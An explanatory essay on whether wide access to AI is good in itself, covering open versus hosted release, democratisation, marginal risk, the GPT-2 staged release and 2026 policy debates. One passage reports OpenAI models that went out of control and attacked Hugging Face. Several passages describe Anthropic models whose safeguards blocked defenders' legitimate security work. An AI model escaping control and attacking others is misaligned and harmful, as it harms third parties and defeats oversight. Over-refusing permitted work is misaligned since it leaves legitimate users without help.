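# Is broad access to AI good in itself? When spreading a technology does more good than harm

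## What access to a technology means, and three ways it could be good

Broad access to artificial intelligence means that many people can use it, not only the companies that build it and their largest customers. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether that is good in itself or only under certain conditions. On 23 July 2026 Greg Brockman, president of the American AI company OpenAI, told reporters that "having more models, more usage, that is a good thing", according to the news site Formosa Deportiva. Four days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, denied in a statement on Anthropic's website that "broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers".

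Brockman was judging what is good, while Amodei was rejecting a prediction about who comes out ahead when a powerful tool spreads. Someone could agree with both, holding that wide use of AI is good and that it favours attackers in some fields. In much of the argument about access, people likewise address different questions, partly because they use "access", "open", "democratise" and "good" in several senses without saying which they mean.

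### Access and release

Release is a developer's decision to make a model available to certain people in a certain form. Access is the practical ability to use the model, which depends on price, skill, language and infrastructure as well as permission. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that debates about "open" and "closed" AI focus too much on release and too little on access. It divides access into resourcing (whether people can pay for the model and the machines that run it), technical usability (whether they can operate it) and utility (whether it is useful to them, for instance in their own language).

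Their price comparison from early 2025 shows the gap. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, for free. Running it at home took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that was also free to download, needed about $256,000 of processors, but its developer would run it for customers on its own machines for $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). For nearly everyone, the paid service gave more access than the free download.

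The largest downloadable models have since become harder to run. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which performs close to the best American models and takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026) calculated what it would cost an employer to run the free model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors, which cost more than 17 million yuan and draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load. Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million tokens of output. Small models need less hardware, and Solaiman and colleagues mention a reduced version of a DeepSeek model that runs on a personal computer.

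People can also have permission to use a model that somebody else runs, yet be unable to use it for a particular task. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had gone out of control attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, said that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards did not distinguish Hugging Face, the defender, from an attacker. Hugging Face had general access to Fable 5 but could not use it for this analysis, so it turned to a downloadable Chinese model.

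A release announcement is poor evidence that people have gained anything, since a model may be public and still out of reach of most of the public. Cost and difficulty exclude people according to their money and skill, whatever their intentions. A price of several hundred thousand dollars excludes a university department in a poor country but not a well-funded criminal group. When an easy interface removes the barrier, it also does so for people who intend harm. Solaiman and colleagues point to simple apps, built on image models, that people have used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

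### What each form of release lets a developer undo

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The forms of release differ mainly in who holds the weights.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Hundreds of millions of people can use such a service without anyone outside the company holding a copy of the model. The developer can watch for misuse, limit how much anyone uses, block an account, tighten a filter, or withdraw the model entirely. Governments can also pressure a developer to withdraw a model. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off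 the market over security concerns. Hosting makes access reversible, but it also gives customers less control, because the model they rely on can change or disappear without notice.

A developer cannot fully withdraw even a hosted model. Users keep the outputs they already have, and a competitor can train a new model on those outputs, a technique called distillation. White House officials have accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable; Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends reported the accusation. If the officials are right, anyone can now download a model with some of Fable's ability.

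Tiered access gives different groups different levels of capability. For example, the public might get a version that refuses certain biology requests, while a laboratory that has proved its identity gets one that answers them. The developer can move a user down a tier or close the tier. The main difficulty is deciding who qualifies. Solaiman and colleagues note that identity checks raise privacy problems, and that a list based on field of expertise may leave out people whose contributions nobody foresaw. A developer can also tier access by time, which researchers call staged release. It releases a weaker version and studies how people use it before deciding whether to release a stronger one.

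All of this depends on the weights not leaking. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Somebody leaked them a week later, and they have circulated freely since. Google Research held back the code for a technique that clones artistic styles, and an outside programmer reproduced it within 11 days. Neither policy restricted much for long, so Seger and colleagues ask for realism about what a release policy will do, whatever its stated purpose.

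An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. It need not be fully open source; Moonshot, for example, has not published all of K3's training data. Once the weights are released, the developer can undo almost nothing. It can delete the files from its own site and ask hosting platforms to do the same, which slows new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. It can also attach a licence, but this is hard to enforce against someone running the model in private. Both supporters and critics of open weights accept these limits. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of such models, concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei makes the same point as a warning.

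Permanence is much of the appeal for users. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps its data in the building and knows that the model will be the same next year. Permanence also matters to the developer's decision, because a developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are published.

### Four meanings of "democratisation"

Companies often describe wider access as the democratisation of AI. Seger and colleagues found four different things under the phrase.

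- *Democratising use* means making AI easier for many people to use. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, promised that it would "empower billions of people to create stunning art within seconds".
- *Democratising development* means letting more people build and adapt AI systems. Stability's then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam besides the Vietnamese.
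- *Democratising profits* means spreading the money that AI earns, through taxes, philanthropy or a binding promise by companies to give away part of any enormous windfall.
- *Democratising governance* means giving the people whom AI affects a say in how others build, share and use it.

Broadening use, development or profits means getting more of something to more people, but governance concerns who decides, and the people who decide may want less access. Suppose a country convenes a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, to consider an image model about to be released with open weights. After hearing from artists, software developers, and women whose faces strangers have put into fake pornography, the members vote that the model's developer may offer it only as a hosted service with filters. The decision makes governance more democratic but development less so, because the programmer in Hanoi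 can no longer take the model apart and rebuild it. Use may hardly change if the service is cheap, and the profits probably end up more concentrated in the company that runs it.

Such a vote is ordinary. Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, lists speed limits, restrictions on owning firearms and controls on medicines as cases where democracies limit access. She also finds it ironic that Mostaque defended open release as a way to avoid "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the technology, when one company, Stability, had decided alone that everybody should have a tool that can make both art and damaging fakes of real people.

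Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, and that the value of spreading use, development or profits comes from the interests and values of the people affected. This is a persuasive objection to the word "democratization". Someone who means "available to everyone" should say so, rather than imply that people voted for it. The argument is less useful for deciding what should happen, because a vote doesn't establish whether wider access would do good. By their own account, a democratic process aims at legitimacy, meaning that people accept the decision as fair, and people can accept a decision as fair even when it is wrong. An assembly can misjudge a model's risks, and a national assembly has no mandate from people abroad who would have used the model or been harmed by it.

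### Inherently, presumptively or conditionally good

Three claims hide in the sentence "access is good". They call for different evidence, so it matters which one a speaker has in mind.

Access is *inherently* good if it is good regardless of its consequences. On this view, when a thousand more people gain the use of a tool, something good has happened even if none of them benefits. Someone who holds this view can still oppose some releases, because a larger harm can outweigh the good of access. Evidence about consequences can show that this has happened, but it cannot refute the claim that access is good in itself.

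Access is *presumptively* good if the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to restrict it. This is a rule for acting when the evidence is thin or mixed, as it usually is with a new model. Release goes ahead unless someone makes a strong enough case against it. The rule will permit far more if that case requires proof of harm already done than if a credible forecast is enough.

Access is *conditionally* good if it is good only when certain conditions hold, for example that people benefit and that it does not expose many of them to serious risk. Anyone who makes this claim should explain what the conditions are and how to check them.

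The three views differ over a case that Seger and colleagues discuss, AI tools for discovering drugs, which a chemist can easily repurpose to look for poisons. Few people, mostly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from using such a tool themselves, while the harm from a new chemical weapon could be large. Someone who thinks access is inherently good will say that opening the tool to everyone still has some value, and then has to weigh that value against the danger. On the presumptive view, the tool should be released unless an objector can show that the danger is real enough, and the published work on toxins might well be sufficient to show this. On the conditional view, with the two conditions just given, nobody has yet shown that release is good, because the benefit to most users is slight and the risk to everyone else may not be.

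A person can hold both the presumptive and conditional claims, believing that access is good only when it helps people, but that it helps them so often that officials should need a strong reason to interfere. In practice, people disagree about unclear cases, where someone must decide even though nobody has measured the benefits or the risks. Brockman's remark fits either the inherent or the presumptive reading. Seger and colleagues reject the inherent reading, writing that the democratisation of use, development and profits is "not inherently good".

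### Good compared with what

A release is *net positive* if it does more good than harm, and that phrase has no definite meaning until someone names the alternative. Write B for the benefits of a course of action and H for its expected harms, meaning each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The net value of a release R compared with an alternative A is then

(B(R) − H(R)) − (B(A) − H(A)).

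Instead of releasing a model, a developer can usually host it, limit it to certain users, or hold it back for six months while others repair the weaknesses it would expose. People who call a release net positive often ignore these options and implicitly compare the release with the model not existing at all.

The drug-discovery tool shows how much this matters. The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units. Each entry is the benefits minus the expected harms for the world as a whole.

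| What the developer does | No similar tool exists | A rival's open-weight equivalent is already out |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 − 0 = 0 | 95 − 39 = 56 |
| Tiered access for vetted laboratories | 90 − 5 = 85 | 98 − 39 = 59 |
| Open weights | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 40 = 60 |

Where no similar tool exists, publishing the weights is worth 60 more than doing nothing and 25 less than tiered access. "Open release is net positive" and "open release is a mistake" are therefore both true, depending on the alternative. Tiered access does so well because people can benefit from the tool without using it themselves. Seger and colleagues point out that a few designated laboratories could run it under controls and the resulting medicines could go to anyone who needs them. By contrast, hardly anyone can benefit from an AI tutor without using it, so restricting it would sacrifice far more of the benefit.

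Once a rival's equivalent is in circulation, most of the harm will happen whatever the developer does. The marginal risk of the developer's release, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already makes possible, falls from 40 to 1, and open weights score slightly better than tiered access. The tool itself is the same in both columns. But the figures in the right-hand column apply only if the rival's release is already settled. If both companies are still deciding, and each publishes because it expects the other to, each will be right that its marginal risk is small, yet together they will have caused all 40 units of expected harm.

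## The view that wider access is good by default

Brockman made his remark that more models and more usage are a good thing when journalists asked him about a possible ban. The Trump administration was considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He said that the way people evaluate a model matters more than who created it, but he did not say that he disagreed with a ban, as Forlini notes in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The two main written statements of the view also leave room for exceptions, since they treat access as good by default rather than inherently good.

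### Who holds it, and why

In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says he wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He expects that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power over it "in a decentralized way". Three of his five principles favour access. He promises access for everyone and democratic control of the key decisions under "democratization", and broad freedom for users under "empowerment". Under "universal prosperity", he predicts that people with cheap, powerful AI will find new ways to create value. The other two principles, "resilience" and "adaptability", allow for limits.

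The other statement is the open letter on open weights that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026. About 25 companies signed at first, and more than 270 had by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories want open-weight models to spread AI into "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". They admit such models carry "real and distinct risks", but say prohibition is the wrong response.

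Many of these companies would profit from what they recommend. Shepard (2026) points out that wider adoption of open models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia, and OpenAI earns its money from people using its models. That is a reason to check their factual claims, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong, since someone with nothing to sell could make the same ones. This section states their four arguments as strongly as possible.

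- *Liberty.* Adults usually know better than a company or an official what is useful to them. Keeping a tool from them puts somebody else's judgement in place of their own, which nobody should do without a good reason. So adults should have the tool unless there is such a reason.
- *Equality.* People who have a powerful tool gain an advantage over people who lack it, at work and in education. Money largely decides who gets it first, which is unfair. So once some people have it, the rest should have it too.
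- *Discovery.* No authority can foresee the best uses of a general-purpose technology. People find those uses by trying the technology on problems they know well, and they can't try what they can't use. So many people in different circumstances should have access.
- *Competition.* When a few companies control a technology, they can charge high prices and keep most of the gains. More suppliers force prices down and let customers leave. So many suppliers should be free to offer it, and customers free to choose among them.

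### Liberty and equality

The liberty argument comes closest to showing that access is good in itself. People can value having a choice apart from what they choose. Someone who never travels, for example, is still freer for having a passport. On this reasoning, each person who gains access to a model gains a little freedom, even if they never use it. But this makes access valuable for the freedom it adds, and some tools add far more than others. A blind person would lose a great deal of freedom without the only program that reads documents aloud in her language, while most people would lose almost none if they could not use a program for designing toxins.

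Altman promises users the autonomy they need and says that OpenAI will "allow as much as we reasonably can". The word "reasonably" matters because an adult's judgement that a model is worth the risk settles the question only when no one else bears that risk. A man who uses an image model to make fake pornography of a colleague may judge correctly that the model is useful to him, but the colleague bears the harm.

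The argument is also stronger against a government than against a developer. A law against downloading Kimi K3 would stop adults from getting it from a willing supplier. A developer that keeps its weights private is declining to give away something it made, and other people's wish to use the model doesn't by itself oblige the developer to release it.

Equality might be one reason to think wider access is good by default. The United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in *General comment No. 25* (2020), describes how unequal access can reinforce itself. Richer households buy the latest innovations and become more productive, which then seems to justify their higher incomes. The committee wants governments to break this cycle by favouring innovations that serve poor people and making sure that poor people can use them.

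The argument from equality gives no reason to release a model that nobody has yet, because withholding it from everyone treats them equally. The argument also depends on the tool making people better off, which researchers can test in trials. If two firms bidding for one contract both get the same AI system, neither gains an edge over the other, so any benefit must come from better bids or less work. The equality case for wider access is therefore strong when a tool is useful and some people already have it.

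Somebody who cares chiefly about equality would also want more than permission to use AI, such as subsidies, training and models in more languages, and could regard the release of a model that only large firms can afford to run as a step backwards. OpenAI (2026), in its public policy agenda, cites the free version of ChatGPT and reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 a year than over. Most of the world's workers earn less than that, so the figure would hold even if the service reached mainly the better-off. Free access to a weaker model narrows the gap between people with and without access to AI, but leaves a gap between people who can pay for the best model and people who can't. Big Technology, in *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, reports that Brockman wants AI to "uplift everyone" but expects the most advanced models always to be the most expensive tier.

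### Discovery and competition

OpenAI's early forecasts show how hard it is to foresee a technology's uses. When it announced its language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company expected such systems to lead to writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition, but it did not list programming. Six months later, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) mentioned programming among the beneficial uses. Anthropic now produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). This example supports the premise that developers miss important uses. It is weaker evidence that millions of people must have access before anyone finds them, since a few hundred curious programmers might have been enough.

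Wide use also reveals harms. After two years of offering language models to outside developers through a hosted service, OpenAI reported that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most", and that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have. If nobody can foresee either the best or the worst uses of a model, trial and error is a good way to find them only while the errors are small enough to correct. The discovery argument therefore supports broad hosted access, widened in stages, more clearly than it supports open weights. Defenders of open weights can answer that a host's filters block useful experiments along with harmful ones, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack on its systems.

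Either way, the argument is that access is good because of what people learn from it. A new user who does what a million others already do adds almost nothing to discovery, however much she benefits.

The signatories of the letter rely most heavily on competition, and they make three economic claims for open weights. The first is that organisations can save money by using a small, specialised model for routine work and paying for the most advanced models only when they need them. The second is that open weights create rivalry among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among the companies that train models. The third is that a customer who holds the weights can keep its data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one provider. Smaller firms also worry about dependence. According to The Indian Express article *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support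 open-weight AI*, a group of more than 200 startups warned the US government on 22 July that restricting foreign models could create a monopoly among the AI giants.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also signed the letter. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money. If that is right, their users pay far less for each unit of work. Part of the difference may arise because companies use open models for easy jobs and expensive models for hard ones, as the letter recommends. Brockman, whose company sells the expensive models, told reporters that open models are not "magically cheap", since everything runs on the same hardware. He has a point about the largest models, since Kimi K3 is expensive to run.

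Krikorian himself doubts that weights alone give customers control. He thinks power is moving to the software around the model, which determines what the model can read, remember and do. He compares users of this software to farmers who bought tractors outright and found that the manufacturer still controlled the tractors' software. A company can download a free model and still find it hard to leave the supplier whose software stores the company's records.

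Wide access also doesn't require competition. The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, observes that Altman promises AI for every user but does not mention competing providers. One company could serve the whole world at a low price, giving everyone access without the benefits of competition. Competition has drawbacks too. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, worried about intense competitive pressure, signed a public statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The economic case for access therefore depends on whether the lower prices or better products that competition brings outweigh the haste it encourages.

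### The right to share in scientific progress

People who think access is good in itself can find support in human-rights law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interpreted that article in a 2020 general comment, which discusses artificial intelligence among other new technologies. The comment is influential but is not law, and *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, by Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, describes it as a non-binding pronouncement.

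The committee writes that the right has "an intrinsic value" and is also a means to food, health and other rights. It asks governments to remove laws that unjustifiably limit access to science and its applications, and to ensure access to the applications that are critical to other rights. It also wants people to have information about a technology's risks, and to be able to take part in science as well as benefit from it. If a few laboratories ran a drug-discovery model and everyone received the medicines, people would benefit from science without being able to take part in it.

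That does not amount to a right to every tool. Governments may limit access if they do so by law and for the general welfare. The limit must be the least restrictive one that would work, and its burden must not outweigh its benefit. A ban on all open-weight models would fail this test if a rule covering only the most dangerous ones gave the same protection.

The committee also endorses the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible harm before science has fully established it, if the harm would be unacceptable. Its examples of unacceptable harm include threats to human life and harms that are serious and "effectively irreversible". The committee applies the principle more readily to the use of science than to research. An open-weight release can involve both, since a student can study the same model that a company builds a product on.

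The treaty binds the states that have joined it, and the committee asks those states to make technology companies check their effects on human rights. A developer does not breach the treaty merely by keeping its weights private. So the right gives a government strong reason to justify any limit it imposes, and to help people who cannot afford useful technology. The committee sees intrinsic value in sharing in science as a whole, and a government can respect that value while keeping a particular model off the market.

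### GPT-2 and the false alarm

Defenders of access often distrust predictions of harm, and their best-known example is OpenAI's prediction about GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, so the company published a much smaller version and withheld the full weights, the training code and the data. By OpenAI's account, the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

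OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to gain time for discussion. Dario Amodei co-wrote the announcement, and the company thanked Brockman for comments on a draft. The next day, a post on fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), made a case for releasing the model, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

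OpenAI withheld the full model's weights for nine months. In May it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones with partners who worked on AI and security. In deciding whether to release each size, it considered how easily people could use it, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would build an equivalent. By August it had published a version with 774 million parameters and planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or signs of misuse led it to reconsider. It released the full model in November, then reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

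OpenAI later came to see its worry as excessive. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who also co-wrote the 2019 announcement, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry was obviously "misplaced" in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. The documents from 2019 support a kinder judgment, because OpenAI never claimed to be sure that GPT-2 was dangerous, and it released more of the model as it learned more.

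The episode shows that a leading developer can overestimate the danger of its own model, so a developer's warning is not proof. It is much weaker evidence of how often such warnings are wrong. Someone who initially considers every rate of true warnings from 0 to 100% equally likely will expect half of them to be true. After one false alarm, Laplace's rule of succession, (true warnings + 1)/(all warnings + 2), lowers that expectation to (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one third.

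If a delay would prevent the harm, it is worth its cost when

probability that the warning is true × harm > cost of the delay.

To justify waiting, the harm must be more than twice the loss from waiting if its probability is one half, and more than three times the loss if one false alarm lowers that probability to one third. The false alarm therefore changes the decision only when the harm is between two and three times the loss, which would not be the case for a possible catastrophe.

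Even that calculation assumes that GPT-2 resembles later models. In November 2019 OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that when capabilities grow exponentially, people who wait for visible harm will respond too late. He is right that GPT-2's harmlessness doesn't show that a model seven years newer is safe. But a pessimist could use the same argument to dismiss every harmless release as the last one before disaster. Both sides would get better evidence from testing the model in question than from the history of its predecessors.

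### How strong a reason a restriction needs

The signatories of the letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions". This is the more demanding form of the presumption in favour of access, in which a credible forecast of harm is not enough to justify a restriction. The standard works tolerably well for a hosted model, but it is least suitable for the open-weight releases that the letter defends, because by the time harm is demonstrated it may be too late to act. Its supporters can reply that officials who act on forecasts would have blocked GPT-2, and that people rarely notice the benefits they lose when a model is never released. Those are good reasons to make forecasters show their evidence, but they don't justify ignoring a well-supported forecast of irreversible harm.

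Altman sets a different standard for his own company, writing that OpenAI will err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relax constraints as evidence comes in. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to widen access when evidence is thin. He also imagines periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand new dangers such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. He promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he doesn't say what evidence would lead it to make that trade.

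OpenAI has now endorsed both standards. They are compatible if caution applies to a developer's own decisions and demonstrated harm is the test for government action, because a developer can be more careful than the law requires. But one developer's caution does not protect people from a reckless competitor. If governments must wait for demonstrated harm, the least cautious developer with a capable model decides how much risk everyone else bears.

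## The view that wider access is good only on two conditions

The main alternative to a presumption in favour of access is the view that spreading a technology does good only when people benefit from it and it does not expose many of them to significant risk. Someone can therefore reject the presumption without thinking that access is bad.

### The argument in four steps

1. Access to a technology is a means. Its value lies in what people do with it or get from it.
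2. A means is worth spreading only if spreading it benefits people.
3. A benefit to users does not settle the matter, because the same access can expose many people to significant risk, including people who never use the technology.
4. So wider access is net positive only if it benefits people (the benefit condition) and does not expose many people to significant risk (the risk condition).

Someone who values choice for its own sake will reject step 1 but can still use most of the argument by counting the added freedom as a benefit. Every release then meets the benefit condition, at least narrowly, so whether wider access is good depends almost entirely on the risk condition.

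The important word in step 2 is "spreading". If a drug company's model saves thousands of lives, the model is valuable, but whether a million more people should have it depends on what they would add by having it.

The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 establishes that a benefit to users is not enough, but not that a technology does more harm than good whenever it exposes many people to significant risk. Cars expose almost everyone to a significant risk of injury, yet few people conclude that the world would be better without them. To close the gap, a defender of the argument has to say whether we should weigh the risk against the benefits or treat it as unacceptable however large the benefits are.

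### A cost to weigh or a limit

If risk is a harm to weigh against the benefits, a "significant" risk is one large enough to outweigh them, compared with the best alternative. Step 4 then follows, but it amounts to little more than the claim that a release is net positive when it does more good than harm.

If there is a limit on risk, some dangers are too great to impose on people whatever they get in return. A release that crosses the limit might still do more good than harm, so "acceptable" is a more accurate word than "good" here: wider access is acceptable only if it meets both conditions.

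Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model's weights would save 1,000 lives a year through better medical advice but add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. The expected deaths from the epidemic are 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 a year, so someone who weighs the two finds an expected gain of 900 lives a year and publishes. Someone who will accept no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an epidemic refuses. If the medical benefit doubles, the expected gain rises to 1,900 lives a year, but the second person still refuses because the chance of an epidemic is still above their limit.

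Writers on AI release use both readings, often without saying which. In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues weigh risks against benefits, and would restrict access where people judge the risks to be greater. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) takes the same approach. It finds that open-sourcing had until then brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but expects some models in the near future to carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. It argues that developers should keep those models closed "at least initially", because better safeguards and a more resilient society may later make the same models safe to publish.

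In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object that people often treat openness "as a goal in itself". They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, a condition that concerns risk alone.

In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a rule against publishing the weights of any model in its highest risk tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its "red lines", according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately, and it tests open-weight candidates without the safeguards of its hosted service. It can release models weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model, but those that match or exceed that model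 need further analysis, mitigation and approval. The rule for weaker models relies on marginal risk, so it becomes more permissive whenever a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model.

Weighing works well for common harms, because people can estimate them from experience and correct their mistakes, but it works badly for rare disasters. If the true chance of the epidemic is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year and the gain disappears. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event well enough to tell those two figures apart. So even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to adopt a limit for the worst outcomes, though it will sometimes block a release that would have done good.

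### Sharing the benefits without sharing the tool

Seger and colleagues argue that democratising the use of AI is not inherently good, because easier access can have both beneficial and harmful consequences. That supports steps 1 and 3. But they judge access by the values of the people affected, who could vote for a release that turns out to harm them. On the two-condition view, that release would still be bad.

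Few people need the drug-discovery tool and anyone could misuse it, so Seger and colleagues propose a designated user, someone permitted to operate a high-risk system for the community's benefit. They compare such restrictions to the rules for laboratories that contain hazards and the treaties on nuclear weapons.

Sharing a technology's benefits is therefore different from sharing access to it. Almost everyone might gain from the drug-discovery tool even though almost nobody would gain from having it themselves. The benefit condition has to be about the gains from access, because otherwise any useful invention would meet it.

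Restricting a tool to a designated user reduces the danger, but it can replace wide access only when other people can benefit from the results without using the tool, as they can with a medicine or a vaccine. Even then, somebody has to make sure the results reach them. A laboratory with sole use of the tool may ignore a rare disease that an outside researcher would have studied, or charge more for a medicine than patients can pay. A government could require the laboratory, as a condition of its licence, to study neglected diseases or keep to a maximum price.

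### A uranium kit, a drug-discovery tool and a chatbot

In the 1950s parents could buy their children the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a kit for measuring radioactivity that contained real uranium. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues cite the kit as evidence that access to something is "not straightforwardly a good thing". They accept that nobody was going to make a nuclear weapon with it, but they worry about the danger of spreading radioactive material.

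The kit probably taught some children physics, but a teacher with one sample could show the same experiment to a whole class, so putting a sample in every home adds little benefit. The risk is harder to judge. The kit fails the risk condition if a child received a high dose of radiation but passes if the dose was tiny, in which case the best objection is that the classroom experiment was a better alternative. Acosta-Navas and colleagues don't estimate the dose, so the example persuades mainly because uranium sounds dangerous.

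The drug-discovery tool fails more clearly when anyone can download it. The two readings of the risk condition still give different advice if no laboratory can be trusted as a designated user. Someone who weighs benefits against harms might then publish the tool if the medicines would save more lives than chemical attacks were likely to take. Someone who sets a limit on risk would not publish it if the chance of an attack exceeded that limit, and would accept the loss of the medicines.

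An ordinary chatbot is different because most of its benefits come from using it. Seger and colleagues mention medical advice for people who live far from a doctor or cannot afford one, and help with formal letters for people who have little schooling or don't know the language well. Among the harms, Acosta-Navas and colleagues list tailored disinformation, accurate instructions for making methamphetamine, and nonsense that looks like science. In their paper on open-sourcing, Seger and colleagues add scams in which the victim believes a friend or relative is calling.

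Fraud harms many people and can ruin them. If that is enough to cross a limit, the limit rules out telephones and email as well as chatbots. Anyone who treats the risk condition as a limit should therefore reserve it for much worse harms and weigh the others against the benefits. An ordinary chatbot then passes, provided that its users really do benefit.

It makes more sense to apply the conditions to each capability than to a chatbot as a whole, because a chatbot's abilities change. A service that drafts letters this year may be able to break into computer networks next year. A company that hosts the model can try to separate capabilities by refusing dangerous requests and answering the others, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot, because users can remove the refusals.

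### Vague terms, paternalism and trust

Critics can fairly say that "many" and "significant" are vague. Suppose a release gives each of 100 million people a one in a million chance of dying. This could mean that about 100 of them will almost certainly die in separate accidents, or that there is a one in a million chance that all 100 million die together. The number of people exposed, the risk to each and the expected deaths are the same in both cases, but many people would think the second much worse. A usable condition has to specify the size of the disaster as well as the number of people at risk.

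Seger and colleagues say that choosing acceptable risk thresholds is one of the "hard normative questions" that people will answer differently depending on their culture and priorities. More research on a model won't remove that disagreement. Developers and regulators can still replace the vague words with stated limits, which at least lets others see their decisions and object.

A second objection is that the view invites officials or companies to restrict adults for their own good. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains of the "increasingly-nanny-state-like restrictions" on hosted models, and thinks open weights might determine whether people live as free yeomen or as "corporate serfs". Restrictions also block people with good reasons to ask. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that several security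 researchers have complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 block cybersecurity questions even from defenders.

The objection is strongest against the benefit condition. If a company refuses someone a tool because it thinks she wouldn't benefit, it substitutes its judgement for hers. Defenders of the two-condition view can avoid this by separating what is good from what anyone should prevent. When people gain nothing from a technology, there is no reason to subsidise or promote it, but also none to forbid it. Only the risk condition should justify a restriction, and it mostly protects other people from the user. This reply doesn't answer the security researchers' complaint. They pose little danger to anyone, but the safeguards stop them because the host cannot tell them from attackers.

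A designated user may still misuse the tool or fail to guard it, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights suggests. The people who decide what is too dangerous may also have something to gain. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the large laboratories' views about safety are "very genuinely held", but that cheaper open models threaten their business. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of the same conflict of interest.

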